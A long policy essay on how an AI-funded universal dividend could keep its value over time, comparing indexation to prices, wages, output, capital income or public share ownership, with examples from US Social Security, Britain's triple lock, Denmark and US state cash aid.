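People don't need economic leverage to protect a payment. Pensioners can't strike, and many pay little income tax. Yet *Social Policy Responses to Rising Inflation in Canada and the United States* (Béland, Dinan and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 70 million Social Security recipients got an increase of 8.7% for 2023, after 5.9% the year before. Congress didn't have to act, because the increases are automatic.

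Pensioners also vote in large numbers and have strong organisations, and most of them paid contributions for decades and feel they have earned the money. Recipients of an AI dividend would have no contributions to point to, but they would include almost everyone, including pensioners and the middle class, and a payment that most voters receive is hard to attack. Wide coverage isn't enough without competitive elections, as Iran's payment showed.

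It is harder for the theory to explain why some aid to groups with little political weight keeps up with prices. SNAP, the American food aid programme once called food stamps, serves about 41 million people on low incomes, and its maximum benefit follows the cost of a basic diet. Supplemental Security Income (SSI), for poor people who are old or disabled, also rises with prices. Its maximum federal payment for one person rose from $470 a month in 1996 to $994 in 2026, almost exactly matching inflation. Cash aid in Arkansas didn't rise over those years.

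These recipients benefited from ties to politically stronger groups. SSI goes up by the same percentage as Social Security, so its recipients benefit from whatever protects pensioners. Congress usually renews food aid in the same bill as farm subsidies, which gives politicians from farming states a reason to support it. Fiscal conservatives also had a reason to support automatic increases. Congress had raised Social Security by 15%, 10% and 20% in under three years before it adopted the rule, and President Nixon wanted indexation partly to stop politicians from outbidding each other before elections. Taiwan's parties were doing much the same with their rival cash handouts. A finance ministry that dislikes an AI dividend might still accept a rule for raising it if the alternative were parties competing to promise larger increases every election year.

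Congress could still cut these benefits despite the rules, but it had to vote to do so. The 1996 welfare law lowered the maximum food benefit from 103% of the cost of the basic diet to 100%. Recipients with little political power can also sometimes gain through technical changes. In 2018 Congress told the agriculture department to update the basic diet, and in 2021 the department's new version raised maximum benefits by 21%.

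Without an indexation rule, much depends on politics, as minimum wages in Canada and the United States show. When Béland and colleagues wrote, Canada's federal minimum wage was C$16.65 an hour and the lowest provincial one was C$13, while the American federal minimum was still $7.25. Canada's federal minimum has followed prices by law since 2021, and some provinces, including Ontario, have similar rules. Béland and colleagues are therefore only partly right to describe Canadian minimum wages as unindexed and to attribute the increases to political will and governments' eagerness to take credit.

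Canada's tax credit for people on low incomes is a better example of political will. The credit already rises with prices, but in 2022 Parliament also doubled it for six months, and in 2023 the government added a one-off "grocery rebate". The governing Liberals lacked a majority and depended on a party to their left, which wanted more help for households. In the United States, the Democrats controlled Congress so narrowly that one or two senators could stop a bill, and in December 2022 Congress voted to end its emergency food aid, which cost the average recipient about $90 a month. Discretionary increases can protect people through a burst of inflation if parties that want them hold the balance of power. But temporary help doesn't raise the basic amount, and Canada's response covered only a few years, while an AI dividend would have to last for decades.

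### States that live on oil

Oil-rich states come closest to the situation that Drago and Laine fear, because their governments can fund themselves without taxing many people. Their results differ widely. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income per head between 1995 and 2014, a little over $8,000. Both were very poor in the 1970s, and each had a single autocratic ruler throughout the period. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the oil money.

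Saudi Arabia and Oman show that a government can rely on oil revenue and still spend heavily on its people. Irwin and colleagues write that most citizens of these two countries and Venezuela live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman.

Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to threats of revolt, which pushed some rulers, including Oman's, to build welfare states. Drago and Laine accept this history but doubt that it is very reassuring. They argue that the ruler's underlying incentive doesn't change, so he can return to repression once the danger passes, and that AI would help him spot a revolt before it became dangerous. This is the commitment problem again, with q falling towards zero.

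Democracies have done better. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had decades of stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 for each citizen. The vote might also survive automation. No modern democracy takes the vote away from people who stop working or paying income tax, so citizens of a rich democracy start from a much better position than Equatorial Guinea's did.

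But Norway still needs its people. About 70% of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and Norwegians run its offices, army and police. Its record is good evidence about a state with a large outside income, but weaker evidence about one that hardly needs workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections could continue in such a state while mattering less and less, as politicians came to rely on AI systems to write laws that few voters could understand. Nobody has evidence for or against this yet.

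### What fixing the terms early can achieve

Setting the terms early offers limited protection, because a legislature that can pass a rule can usually repeal it. If citizens had no influence left, a law from 2027 would not protect them for long. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine also expect institutional solutions alone to be unstable. They would rather build technology that keeps people economically useful, and spread ownership and control of AI widely enough that no small group can ignore everyone else.

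An indexation rule adopted early usually helps when recipients have some political influence but not much, because people who could never win an increase may still be able to stop the government from suspending the rule. The US benefits that kept their value did so under rules from the 1970s, and their recipients have not had to win a new increase every year.

The rule is also easier to pass early, while the dividend is still small. Companies that expect to pay a large share of the taxes later have less reason to fight it then, and legislatures find it easier to promise a share of future growth than to take money from people now.

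Setting the rules early is risky because that is when people know least about how AI will affect prices, wages and profits. A bad formula with strong protection is hard to fix, and recipients may lack the power to get it changed. Canadian pensioners have fallen behind even though their rule works exactly as designed. A sensible compromise is a law that sets a minimum rate of increase, which is hard to lower but which any later legislature can exceed by an ordinary vote.

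### Recipients without a vote

The reassuring evidence above comes mostly from citizens of democracies. Foreign residents are in a weaker position. They work, pay taxes and can strike, but most can't vote in national elections, so automation could take away nearly all their leverage. A dividend law that covers them should uprate their payments by the same rule as everyone else's, so that a government can't let theirs lose value while raising the rest.

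People in other countries would have even less power to protect their payments. If the United States or China paid a dividend abroad, the recipients would already be in the position that Kulveit and colleagues fear for everybody. They don't vote, pay taxes or serve in the army there, so a government that stopped paying them would lose nothing at the next election. British foreign aid gives an idea of what to expect. In 2015 Britain passed a law committing the government to spend 0.7% of national income on aid, which was in effect an indexed payment to people abroad. The government cut aid to 0.5% in 2021 and in 2025 announced a further cut to 0.3%, without repealing the law. It made these cuts openly rather than letting the payments erode, but they show that a formula gives little protection when no voters depend on it.

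Irwin and colleagues suggest a token tax as a way round this. Taxes on the profits of the leading AI companies would mostly go to a few rich countries and China, where nearly all of those companies are. A token tax would go to the country where people use the AI. Kenya, for example, could tax AI use in Kenya and pay its own dividend, so Kenyans would be claiming the money from a government they elect. Irwin and colleagues recognise that the countries with the big AI companies might try to block such taxes.

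## Indexing to prices or wages

Governments that raise pensions and benefits by rule usually tie them to consumer prices, wages or a mix of the two. Linking a payment to prices protects its purchasing power, while linking it to wages protects its value relative to other incomes, as long as wages grow as fast as those incomes. The law also has to specify which months to compare, when the new amount starts and what happens if the index falls.

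### How US pensions follow prices

Social Security, the US federal pension and disability programme, raises its payments every January in line with the CPI-W, a price index for households that live mainly on clerical or hourly wages. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2025) describes the steps. Officials average the index for July, August and September, compare it with the highest average for those months in any earlier year, and round the increase to the nearest tenth of a percent. The average was 308.729 in 2024 and 317.265 in 2025, so payments went up in January 2026 by

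(317.265 − 308.729) ÷ 308.729 = 2.8%

Social Security benefits will next rise in January 2027, by 3.6%, or about $75 a month for the average retired person, according to the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Announces 3.6 Percent Benefit Increase for 2027* (2026).

The payment lags behind prices because each January's amount is based on the previous summer's prices and then stays the same for a year. Pensions rose by 5.9% in January 2022, but that summer prices were 8.7% higher than a year earlier, so the pension bought about 8% less than it would have with an up-to-date index. The 8.7% increase arrived in January 2023, without back pay.

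If the index falls, the payment stays the same. The summer average dropped from 215.495 in 2008 to 211.001 in 2009, and pensioners got no increase in January 2010. They got none in 2011 either, because prices had begun to recover but were still below the 2008 peak. In January 2012 they got 3.6%, the whole rise since 2008. If the law had compared each year only with the year before, they would have received 1.5% and then 4.2%, a total of 5.8% for a 3.6% rise in prices. Comparing with the highest earlier figure stops a temporary fall in prices from producing a permanent raise, and an AI dividend law could copy that clause almost word for word.

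The clause that sets the ceiling on earnings subject to Social Security tax is a worse model. The ceiling follows wages, but it can rise only in a year when pensions do. So a year without inflation also holds back the programme's revenue, even if wages are growing.

### The formula error of 1972

Congress passed the automatic rule in 1972, and the first increase under it came in July 1975. The rule contained what the Social Security Administration's history page *Consultant Panel on Social Security (1976)* calls a double-indexing error. A new pension was a percentage of the person's average past earnings, and the law raised that percentage in line with prices. But wages tend to rise with prices too, so inflation raised both the percentage and the earnings.

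Suppose a pension is 40% of earnings of $1,000 a month, and then prices and wages both double. Earnings are now $2,000, so the pension should be $800, but if the percentage doubles too, the pension is $1,600. The actual overshoot was much smaller because the formula averaged earnings over many years, including older, lower wages. This averaging roughly cancelled out the extra increase as long as inflation stayed low. But prices rose by an average of 8.7% a year from 1973 to 1982 while real wages fell, according to *It's Fine to Embrace FDR's Vision of Social Security*, an article in the newsletter Little Known Facts.

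In 1977 Congress decided to index new and existing Social Security pensions separately, so that new pensions follow wages and pensions already in payment follow prices. Snee and Ross, who worked for the Social Security Administration, reported that the 1977 law cut the programme's projected 75-year deficit from more than 8% of taxable earnings to less than 1.5%, though the law also raised taxes.

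The correction left people born from 1917 on with smaller pensions than slightly older people with similar careers, and many of them believed Congress had singled them out. The Commission on the Social Security "Notch" Issue later found no evidence for that, since Congress had meant to lower benefits for all future pensioners. The difference was very visible because Congress had protected people who had already retired on the faulty formula.

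It is disputed whether the error was an accident. Conversable Economist's *When Social Security Went Haywire in the 1970s* (2026) summarises the pension researcher Andrew Biggs's argument that agency staff knew the formula would raise new pensions relative to earnings and kept this from Congress. It quotes the programme's chief actuary complaining in 1970 that senior officials wanted the state to take over nearly all economic security. The complaint is evidence of a motive, but it does not show that anyone had spotted the error. However, Little Known Facts notes that low-paid workers' pensions would have risen significantly relative to their earnings even if the 1972 forecasts had been right, so part of the increase was foreseeable.

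An AI dividend would not be based on an earnings record, but a drafter could still count inflation twice. A law might set the dividend at 2% of average income and then, as an extra safeguard, raise that percentage with prices. Average income already reflects inflation, so at 3% inflation the dividend would climb to 3.6% of average income after 20 years. Testing a draft formula against 10% inflation, falling wages and falling prices would catch most errors of this kind.

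A US Social Security pension loses value relative to wages during retirement, but each new group of retirees starts at a level that has kept up with wages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security Benefits and Price Indexing* (2024). If everyone gets the same AI dividend from birth, no new group starts at a higher level, so a dividend linked to prices loses relative value for as long as incomes grow faster than prices.

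### Which prices to measure

The CPI-W covers households that make up about 30% of the US population, and most pensioners aren't among them. Social Security law referred only to "the Consumer Price Index" because there was just one when it was written. When the Bureau of Labor Statistics began publishing two in 1978, the Social Security Administration chose the CPI-W by regulation.

Some critics want to replace the CPI-W with an index that generally rises faster, such as the experimental one for people aged 62 and over. Others want the chained CPI, which accounts for people switching to cheaper alternatives when something gets more expensive. It rises about a quarter of a percentage point less a year, which makes a payment about 5% smaller after 20 years. American Action Forum argues for it in *SSA Announces 2.8-percent Social Security COLA for 2026*. Munnell (2024) argues in *Social Security's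 COLA* for keeping the CPI-W as a reasonable compromise between the two.

The index for people 62 and older accounts for the different amounts they buy, but it assumes that they shop in the same places and pay the same prices as everyone else, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Hypothetical Social Security Cost-of-Living Adjustment*. It also isn't designed for the many Social Security recipients who are under 62.

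In 2011, Britain switched the index for benefits and pensions from the Retail Prices Index to the Consumer Prices Index, which generally rises more slowly. The switch didn't reduce payments immediately, but it generally made later increases smaller. Drafters who want to prevent this kind of cut should name the index in the law and specify who chooses a successor, and how, if the statistical office stops publishing it.

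### Britain's earnings link and triple lock

From 1975 to 1979 British law raised the basic state pension by prices or earnings, whichever had grown more. From 1980 the pension rose with prices alone. In November 1980 it was £27.15 a week, and would have been £27.60 if the earnings link had continued. By April 1989 it was £43.60, and would have been £53.50 with the link, according to Hansard (1999). Keeping the old rule would have cost an extra £0.2 billion in 1980–81 and £10.9 billion in 1997–98, both in 1997–98 prices, according to Hansard (1997).

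The pension fell from 26% of average full-time earnings in 1979 to 16% in 2008, although its real value did not fall (Pensions Policy Institute, 2024). In 1999 a minister told Parliament that under the price link it would fall to 6.1% of average earnings by 2050 (Hansard, 1999).

A year of low inflation changed the politics. In April 2000 the rule raised the pension by 75p, from £66.75 to £67.50, and pensioners were furious. The government raised it by £5 the following year, according to LCP's *Can the Chancellor escape his pensions triple lock*. The 75p had protected the pension's buying power just as well as the larger increases of the 1980s, which attracted less anger. People notice the size of an increase in pounds much more than its effect on the pension's buying power.

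Parliament restored the earnings link in a 2007 law that took effect in 2011. Since 2012 governments have gone further with the triple lock, which raises the pension by earnings growth, inflation or 2.5%, whichever is highest. The legal minimum is earnings growth, and the rest is a political promise. Each April's increase is based on earnings growth in the year to the previous May–July and inflation in the year to the previous September. McFadden (2026), in *Statutory review of state pension and benefit rates*, announced an increase of 3.9% for April 2027, in line with earnings. Most working-age benefits will rise by 3.5%, in line with prices.

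The triple lock raises the pension faster than either earnings or prices. Suppose prices rise by 10% and wages by 5% one year, then prices by 2% and wages by 7% the next. Over the two years, prices and wages each rise by about 12%. The triple lock raises the pension by 10% and then 7%, a total of nearly 18%, and the extra increase is permanent.

Curtice and Clegg (2026), in *What a ratchet!*, counted eight such unusual years since the policy began, and found that the basic pension is now 11% higher than if it had risen only with earnings. State pensions cost £154 billion a year, around 5% of GDP. The official forecasters originally expected the triple lock to add £5.2 billion a year by 2029–30, but by 2025 they expected £15.5 billion, according to the Intergenerational Foundation's *Unsustainable, unpredictable, and unfair* (2025). Curtice and Clegg estimate the extra cost at £12.6 billion,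 or £9 billion after higher tax receipts and lower means-tested benefits. Karjalainen, in *What do you need to know about the triple lock?*, estimates it at £16 billion, and thinks it could be anywhere from £5 billion to £40 billion a year by 2050, depending on how erratic the economy is.

The Office for Budget Responsibility, Britain's official forecaster, projects in *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) that state pension spending would be about 9% of GDP by 2075–76 with the triple lock and 7% with an earnings link. Other welfare spending would stay near 6% of GDP if benefits followed earnings but fall to about 3% if they followed prices, even though price indexation preserves recipients' buying power.

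Defenders of the triple lock, including the TUC, Britain's trade union federation, see it as a way to undo the damage of 1980. That was a good argument while the pension was low. Curtice and Clegg answer that the new state pension has reached 30% of median full-time earnings, close to the 31% that an official commission recommended in 2005. They would replace the triple lock with a "smoothed" earnings link, similar to Australia's. When prices rise faster than wages, the pension would rise with prices, and it would keep rising only with prices until it returned to its old share of earnings. In the example above, the pension would go up by 10% in the first year and about 2% in the second. If politicians want the pension to grow faster than wages, Curtice and Clegg suggest they say so openly with a rule such as "earnings plus 0.5%".

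For an AI dividend, the smoothed version seems clearly better. Nobody knows how steady prices and wages will be if AI spreads quickly, and under a triple lock every shock would make the dividend permanently more expensive, which would give a government a reason to scrap the rule.

The earnings figure can also be distorted. It rose sharply in 2021 because the pandemic had depressed wages a year earlier, when several million workers were on furlough. The government suspended the triple lock for April 2022 and used prices instead, which required an act of Parliament. A rule for distorted data, written in advance, would have made that act unnecessary.

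### Denmark's delay after 2022

Denmark raises most benefits in line with wage growth two years earlier. When inflation surged in 2022, recipients' real income fell and has still not recovered, according to *Proposal for an Alternative Benefit Indexation Mechanism* by CEFAU, an economics group at Aarhus University. Wages lagged behind prices, and benefits lagged behind wages by another two years.

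CEFAU proposes setting each year's increase to the inflation forecast for the coming year, plus a correction for the error in the last forecast. If the last forecast was 2% but prices rose by 8%, and the forecast for next year is 3%, the next increase would be about 9%, which restores the payment's full value within a year. CEFAU calculates that this method would have made recipients' losses after 2022 smaller and shorter. Over time the payments would grow just as they do now, so the change would affect the timing of increases but not the long-run cost.

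A body independent of the finance ministry needs to make the forecast, because a low forecast saves the government money for a year. The correction limits how long a low forecast can hold payments down, but it does not repay what people lost in the meantime. To repay them, the law would have to provide for a separate payment of arrears.

### How ten American states index cash aid

Only ten states index their TANF benefits. Tran sorts their rules into four methods:

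| Method | State and maximum monthly benefit for a family of three, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Share of the federal poverty level | New Hampshire $1,332, Connecticut $892, Illinois $777, Texas $382 |
| Price index | Maine $895, Ohio $623, Nebraska $584 |
| State's own measure | California $1,175, Wyoming $902 |
| Formula with a percentage that officials reset each year | South Carolina $449 |

The federal poverty level rises with consumer prices, so the first method is also a price link. Maine and Ohio both apply the Social Security increase, but from different starting points. Maine raised its benefit by 20% in October 2024 and indexed it from there, while Ohio has made no increases beyond indexing since January 2009. Nebraska adjusts only every second year, so its benefit falls behind prices in between.

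Tran prefers the poverty-level method because a legislature has to choose a percentage and can be asked to defend it, whereas Ohio's $623 carries forward whatever the state was paying when indexation began. That is an advantage, though Texas has apparently been willing to defend 17%.

California ties its benefit to growth in a fund financed by sales tax and vehicle licence fees. The benefit did not rise in 2025–26 because revenue grew too little. Wyoming uses its own cost-of-living index, which rose by 4.2% in 2025.

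South Carolina pays a percentage of half the poverty level. Officials recalculate the percentage every year from the money appropriated and the expected number of recipients. It probably rose from 33.72% in 2015 to 40.46% in 2024. Tran describes these figures as cuts, but the $449 benefit is 20% of the poverty level, which fits only if the state pays 40.46% of half the poverty level. Recipients can't predict the percentage, and a smaller appropriation could lower the benefit without any change to the formula.

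### Formulas that hide cuts

The political scientist Christoffer Green-Pedersen and colleagues compared Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Britain, and found that governments had quietly cut benefits by not indexing them. But some researchers argue that an automatic formula can also hide a cut. If a government switches pensions from an earnings link to a price link, pensioners still get an increase every year, and few work out what they would have received under the old rule. *Who governs pension indexation?* (2026), a study of Europe, calls this "quiet retrenchment" and describes the idea as the established view in research on pension reform, but says it lacked support from long-term comparisons between countries.

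Britain after 1980 illustrates the theory well, but also shows its limits. The pension lost almost 40% of its relative value over three decades without another vote to cut it after the first. Yet the 75p increase caused an uproar, and within seven years Parliament had voted to restore the earnings link. Recipients with less bargaining power than pensioners might not have regained it.

Governments can also change indexation formulas. Nearly all public pensions in the euro area are adjusted by automatic rules, and EU governments revised those rules repeatedly after the 2008 financial crisis, at first mostly to save money. A simple protection is to require a yearly report that shows the payment as a share of average income, alongside what people would have received under the previous formula.

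### Objections to automatic rules

The Concord Coalition, an American group that campaigns for smaller deficits, objects to the cost of automatic increases. Before 1972, it argues in *History and Future of the Social Security Trust Fund*, Congress could count on rising wages to make a fixed benefit cheaper over time, and automatic increases ended that. This is correct, but the saving came from letting the benefit lose value, and a price link still allows some of that saving when real incomes grow. The objection is much stronger against the triple lock, because nobody can forecast its cost.

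An automatic rule also limits a government's choices. If pensions rise automatically and the budget has to shrink, the cuts fall on whatever isn't indexed, including things voters might care about more. Lawmakers can still vote to suspend an increase, so they mainly lose the ability to save money by doing nothing. A reasonable compromise would let a minister hold back an increase for one year if they publish the reasons and the next increase makes up the difference.

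The case for binding a government to an automatic rule is stronger when recipients can't defend their own interests. Sweden adjusts pensions automatically but left its daily allowance for refugees unchanged from 1994 to at least 2023, by which time the allowance had lost almost 40% of its real value. The OECD makes a similar point about future generations, who can't vote yet but whose interests an automatic rule can take into account.

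Central bankers worry that indexation keeps inflation going. *Public wage and pension indexation in the euro area* (Checherita-Westphal, 2022) explains that when wages and pensions rise in response to higher prices, they can push prices up further, especially if the rise is automatic. Wages have the stronger effect, particularly in the private sector, because employers pass on their costs. An AI dividend isn't a cost of production, so it would affect prices only through people's spending. That effect should be small for a dividend of 2% of average income, but it could be serious for one that replaced most wages.

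The best-supported objection to indexation is that it preserves the starting amount even if that amount is too low. Once a payment rises automatically, legislators have less reason to discuss whether it is enough. In Ohio, this lasted at least 17 years. But leaving increases to legislators didn't work better in the states that never indexed, where most benefits also lost value. Reviewing the amount on a fixed schedule, perhaps every five years, would prompt legislators to reconsider it without putting the yearly increase at risk.

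### Price indexes if AI changes what is expensive

AI might make some things much cheaper, such as software, legal advice and manufactured goods, while housing and services that people want from other people become more expensive. Housing could become more expensive because land near jobs and family is limited. If a nurse or childminder looks after the same number of people as before while productivity rises elsewhere, their services also become relatively more expensive. The Office for Budget Responsibility expects British health spending to rise from 8% of GDP to 13% over the next half century, partly because it assumes that productivity grows more slowly in health care than elsewhere. If new technology removed that gap, the figure would be about 9%, so future health spending depends heavily on whether AI can make care more productive.

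Suppose prices split, and households spend half their money on things that get 5% cheaper each year and half on things that get 5% more expensive. In the first year the two changes cancel out, so inflation is zero and an indexed payment does not rise, even though rent has gone up by 5%. After ten years, the half that got cheaper costs 60% of its original price and the other half costs 163%. If the statistical office keeps the original basket, the index has risen by 11%.

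A $1,000 payment is then worth about $1,114. Someone who spends 80% of their money on the half that became more expensive needs $1,423 to buy the same things as at the start, so for them the payment has lost 22% of its real value. Someone who spends 80% on the other half needs only $805 and is much better off. People with low incomes usually spend a larger share on housing, so they would lose more often. Free public health care or cheap public housing would protect them by moving the rising costs into the government's budget.

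The method of calculating the index matters as well as the basket. Statisticians normally update the basket as people buy more of what has become cheap. If households in the example kept spending half their money on each group, an index with continually updated weights would fall by about 1% over the ten years instead of rising by 11%. Both are defensible measures of the same prices. The gap of about one percentage point a year is far bigger than the quarter point that Americans argue about now.

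Improvements in quality also complicate indexation. If an AI subscription costs the same as last year but does twice as much, a statistical office may record a fall in price, because people get more for their money. Recipients may indeed be better off, but the improvement doesn't help them pay rent.

A separate index based on what low-income recipients buy would help if it tracked the rents they pay as well as the share of their budget that goes on rent. Alternatively, the dividend could stay on a general index, with a separate housing benefit that follows local rents. Raising the dividend each year by whichever index grew most would repeat the British ratchet.

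If AI makes prices fall overall, it matters how payments are adjusted when the index falls. With prices down 2% a year, a payment with a guaranteed 2.5% annual increase like Britain's would buy 57% more after ten years, against 22% more for one frozen in money terms. A government that had not planned for that growth would have a strong reason to repeal the guarantee. A wage index avoids disputes over which goods to include in a price index, but payments tied to it would fall behind output if wages did.

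## Indexing to output, capital income or a share of ownership

American workers' share of what businesses produce fell to a record low of 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr said in a speech covered by EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). A payment linked to workers' earnings since 2001 would have lost roughly 12% or more relative to output.

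AI could make wages fall behind output much faster. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to 2030 in three scenarios, without saying how likely each one is. In the most extreme, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP is 32% higher than it would have been without AI. The average wage is 10% higher, but it leaves out the many people who have lost their jobs, and total labour income is only 0.5% higher. Capital income is 81% higher. A payment linked to wages would miss most of this growth, and one linked to prices would miss all of it.

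Wages may do better than this. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed the research and concluded that full automation could raise or lower them. In the extreme scenario, much depends on how easily investors can add machines. The average wage ends up 30% higher than without AI if adding them is very easy, and 9% lower if it is hard. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, expect the wages of people who build AI to outpace GDP while the wages of people it replaces fall. A drafter can't know in advance which of these will happen, so rules that don't depend on wages are worth considering.

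### Where income goes when AI can do the thinking

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, ask who would receive income if AI could do every economically valuable task better than people. In their framework, production takes physical capital and thinking. Physical capital includes buildings, machines, the chips that run AI and the robots it controls. People or AI can do the thinking. Adding much more of one without the other raises output only a little, so most of the income goes to whoever supplies the scarce one.

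People keep a large share of income as long as some essential tasks need them, because their work limits how much the economy can produce. Once AI can do all the essential tasks, human work is no longer scarce. AI software isn't scarce either, since its owner can copy it onto every available chip. Chips, robots and other equipment are still in short supply, so their owners' share of income rises towards 100%. Growiec and colleagues don't model how markets set prices or how much people save, so they can predict the direction of this change but not when it will happen.

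They write total disposable income as the sum of what people receive after tax. Leaving out income that goes to foreign owners, it is

Inc = (1 − a)rK + (1 − b)wH + (1 − c)pA + T

K is the stock of capital and r is what a unit of it earns in a year. H is human work and w is the wage. A is the amount of AI services and p is their price. The tax rates on the three kinds of income are a, b and c, and T is the total paid out as a basic income.

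If the payment T stays fixed while other income grows, it soon becomes irrelevant. One solution is to make it a fixed share u of total income, so that T = u × Inc. If people have $99,000 each from other sources and u is 1%, the payment is $1,000, which is 1% of the resulting $100,000. It doubles if other income doubles. However, the formula doesn't raise any money. Without a matching tax, it has the same effect as cutting everyone's tax rates.

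The other rule ties the payment to the capital stock (T = uK). Korinek and colleagues assume that capital is worth about 3.5 times yearly output, so if output is $100,000 a head, a payment of $1,000 is about 0.29% of the capital stock per head. Without its own funding, this rule in effect hands back part of the tax on capital. The payment can also fall behind capital income. In the extreme scenario for 2030, the capital stock is 56% larger than without AI, but capital income is 81% higher because each machine brings a higher return.

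Growiec and colleagues argue that a payment funded by capital taxes has to rise with capital income if it is to keep reducing inequality. Suppose capital income is $40,000 per person, and the government takes 2.5% of it to pay everyone $1,000. If capital income grew to nine times that level after inflation and the payment only kept up with prices, a tax of under 0.3% would cover it. The payment would no longer do much to share the gains.

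Jackson and Kanik find a similar contrast in a model where the government taxes the workers who gain from AI to support those replaced by AI. The tax rate needed to keep the replaced workers' consumption constant rises at first and then falls, but the rate needed to keep their share of GDP constant keeps rising.

### Why a payment tied to a token tax would erode

Growiec and colleagues think a token tax might reduce inequality more than a capital tax in the short run, because so few people own AI companies. But they expect the income from AI services to shrink towards zero as a share of output, and the tax revenue would shrink with it.

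Suppose spending on AI services is 5% of output and the government taxes it at 10%, which raises 0.5% of output. If AI use then rises tenfold relative to output while its price falls by 95%, spending drops to 2.5% of output and the tax raises 0.25%. A payment tied to this revenue would lose half its value relative to output, even though people were using far more AI.

A fixed charge per token would avoid the problem at first, since revenue would rise with use. But if the charge began at 10% of the price and the price then fell by 95%, the charge would be twice the new price, and the government would probably have to cut it.

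The prediction that the share falls to zero depends on AI software growing faster than the hardware it runs on. But Growiec and colleagues also assume that thinking and physical capital grow at the same rate in the long run, which under their own formulas gives each a constant share of income. It is therefore uncertain how far token revenue would fall. Token revenue is still a risky measure to index to, because its share of output could rise or fall a lot. A government could use a token tax to help fund an AI dividend without tying the size of people's payments to the tax's revenue.

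### Owning a share of the capital

Universal basic capital gives everyone a non-transferable share in a stock of capital. Payments need no index because they rise and fall with the income of that capital. The scheme also makes the ownership of capital more equal, whereas a tax redistributes only the income. Growiec and colleagues stress that people must not be able to sell or accumulate shares, since ownership would otherwise become concentrated again.

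The idea is older than the current AI boom. The World Economic Forum's *A 'simple policy' to make a universal basic income a reality* (2016) describes a proposal to put a percentage of the shares from every stock market launch into a public fund and pay everyone the dividends. That would miss companies that had already listed and those that stayed private. In *How Do We Pay for Universal Basic Income?*, Santens instead proposes making every corporation with revenue above $100 million issue new shares worth 1.5% of its stock each year, which he estimates could pay every American about $365 a month. If a fund kept those shares instead of selling them, it would own about 26% of each company after 20 years. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* also argues for collecting a tax in shares, partly because they would give the public some control over the companies.

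OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2026 that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough, and he now prefers giving citizens an ownership stake, according to *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026).

Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that ownership has an advantage over taxation if companies move, because shareholders receive dividends wherever a company relocates, while a government can tax only the business within its reach. They also give three reasons why the government might hold shares itself instead of paying cash and letting people buy them. Many people might save too little, concentrated ownership could give a few people too much political power, and a large public fund could invest in private companies that small investors can't reach.

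Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe such ownership as insurance against not knowing how far AI will go. Returns stay modest if AI stalls and probably rise if it transforms the economy, which suits people who would lose their wages only if AI transformed the economy. The insurance could fail if AI replaced many workers but competition kept AI companies' profits low. As with a token tax, the income of a fund that held only companies selling AI software could shrink as a share of output, so the fund should also own chips, data centres, robots and the rest of the economy's capital.

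A fund still needs a rule for how much to pay out. Fast-growing companies often pay no dividends, so people could own a valuable stake for years and receive nothing. The Sanders bill avoids this by basing the payout on the fund's value, at 5% in the first year. A fund also has to keep acquiring shares in new companies, because they may overtake the leading AI companies of 2026.

### Twenty years under five rules

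The following figures are an illustration, not a forecast. Output per head starts at $100,000, and everyone gets 1% of that, or $1,000. In the fast run, prices rise by 2% a year, real output per head grows by 8%, real wages fall by 2%, and capital's share of income rises from 40% to 80%. If the share of people with jobs stays the same, wages end up at about 9% of output, and the remaining 11% goes to the owners of AI software. Growth of 8% lies between the substantial and extreme scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, in which GDP is growing by 5.4% and 15.4% a year by 2030.

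In the slow run, inflation is again 2%, but real output per head also grows by 2% a year. That is close to the current growth in American businesses' output per hour, as reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Labour's share of income recovers from 60% to 65%, so capital's share falls to 35% and real wages grow by 2.4% a year. All payments are given in starting prices.

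| Rule | Fast run, year 20 | Share of output | Slow run, year 20 | Share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never raised | $673 | 0.14% | $673 | 0.45% |
| Tied to wages | $668 | 0.14% | $1,610 | 1.08% |
| Tied to prices | $1,000 | 0.21% | $1,000 | 0.67% |
| Tied to output | $4,661 | 1.00% | $1,486 | 1.00% |
| Tied to capital income | $9,322 | 2.00% | $1,300 | 0.88% |

Because everyone receives the payment, the payment as a share of output per person equals the scheme's cost as a share of total output. Linking the payment to wages is the worst rule in the fast run, slightly worse than never raising it, and the best in the slow run. Linking it to output comes second in both, which is a good reason to prefer that rule when nobody knows which run is more realistic.

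The capital link pays the most in the fast run, where its cost doubles as a share of output but stays at 2.5% of capital income. The doubling matters more for a payment large enough to live on. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, estimated that AI profits alone could fund a payment costing 11% of GDP once AI was five or six times as productive as existing automation. Under a capital link in the fast run, the cost of that payment would rise to 22% of output, but capital income would itself have grown to 80% of output.

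Growiec and colleagues predict that capital owners would oppose indexation and lobby for the payment to grow more slowly than capital income and output, though they call this prediction speculative. In the fast run, owners would save very little in year 1 if the payment followed prices instead of capital income, but by year 20 they would save $8,322 per person a year, about 2.2% of their income. In a country the size of the United States, that is about $2.8 trillion a year.

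### Volatile, movable and late measures

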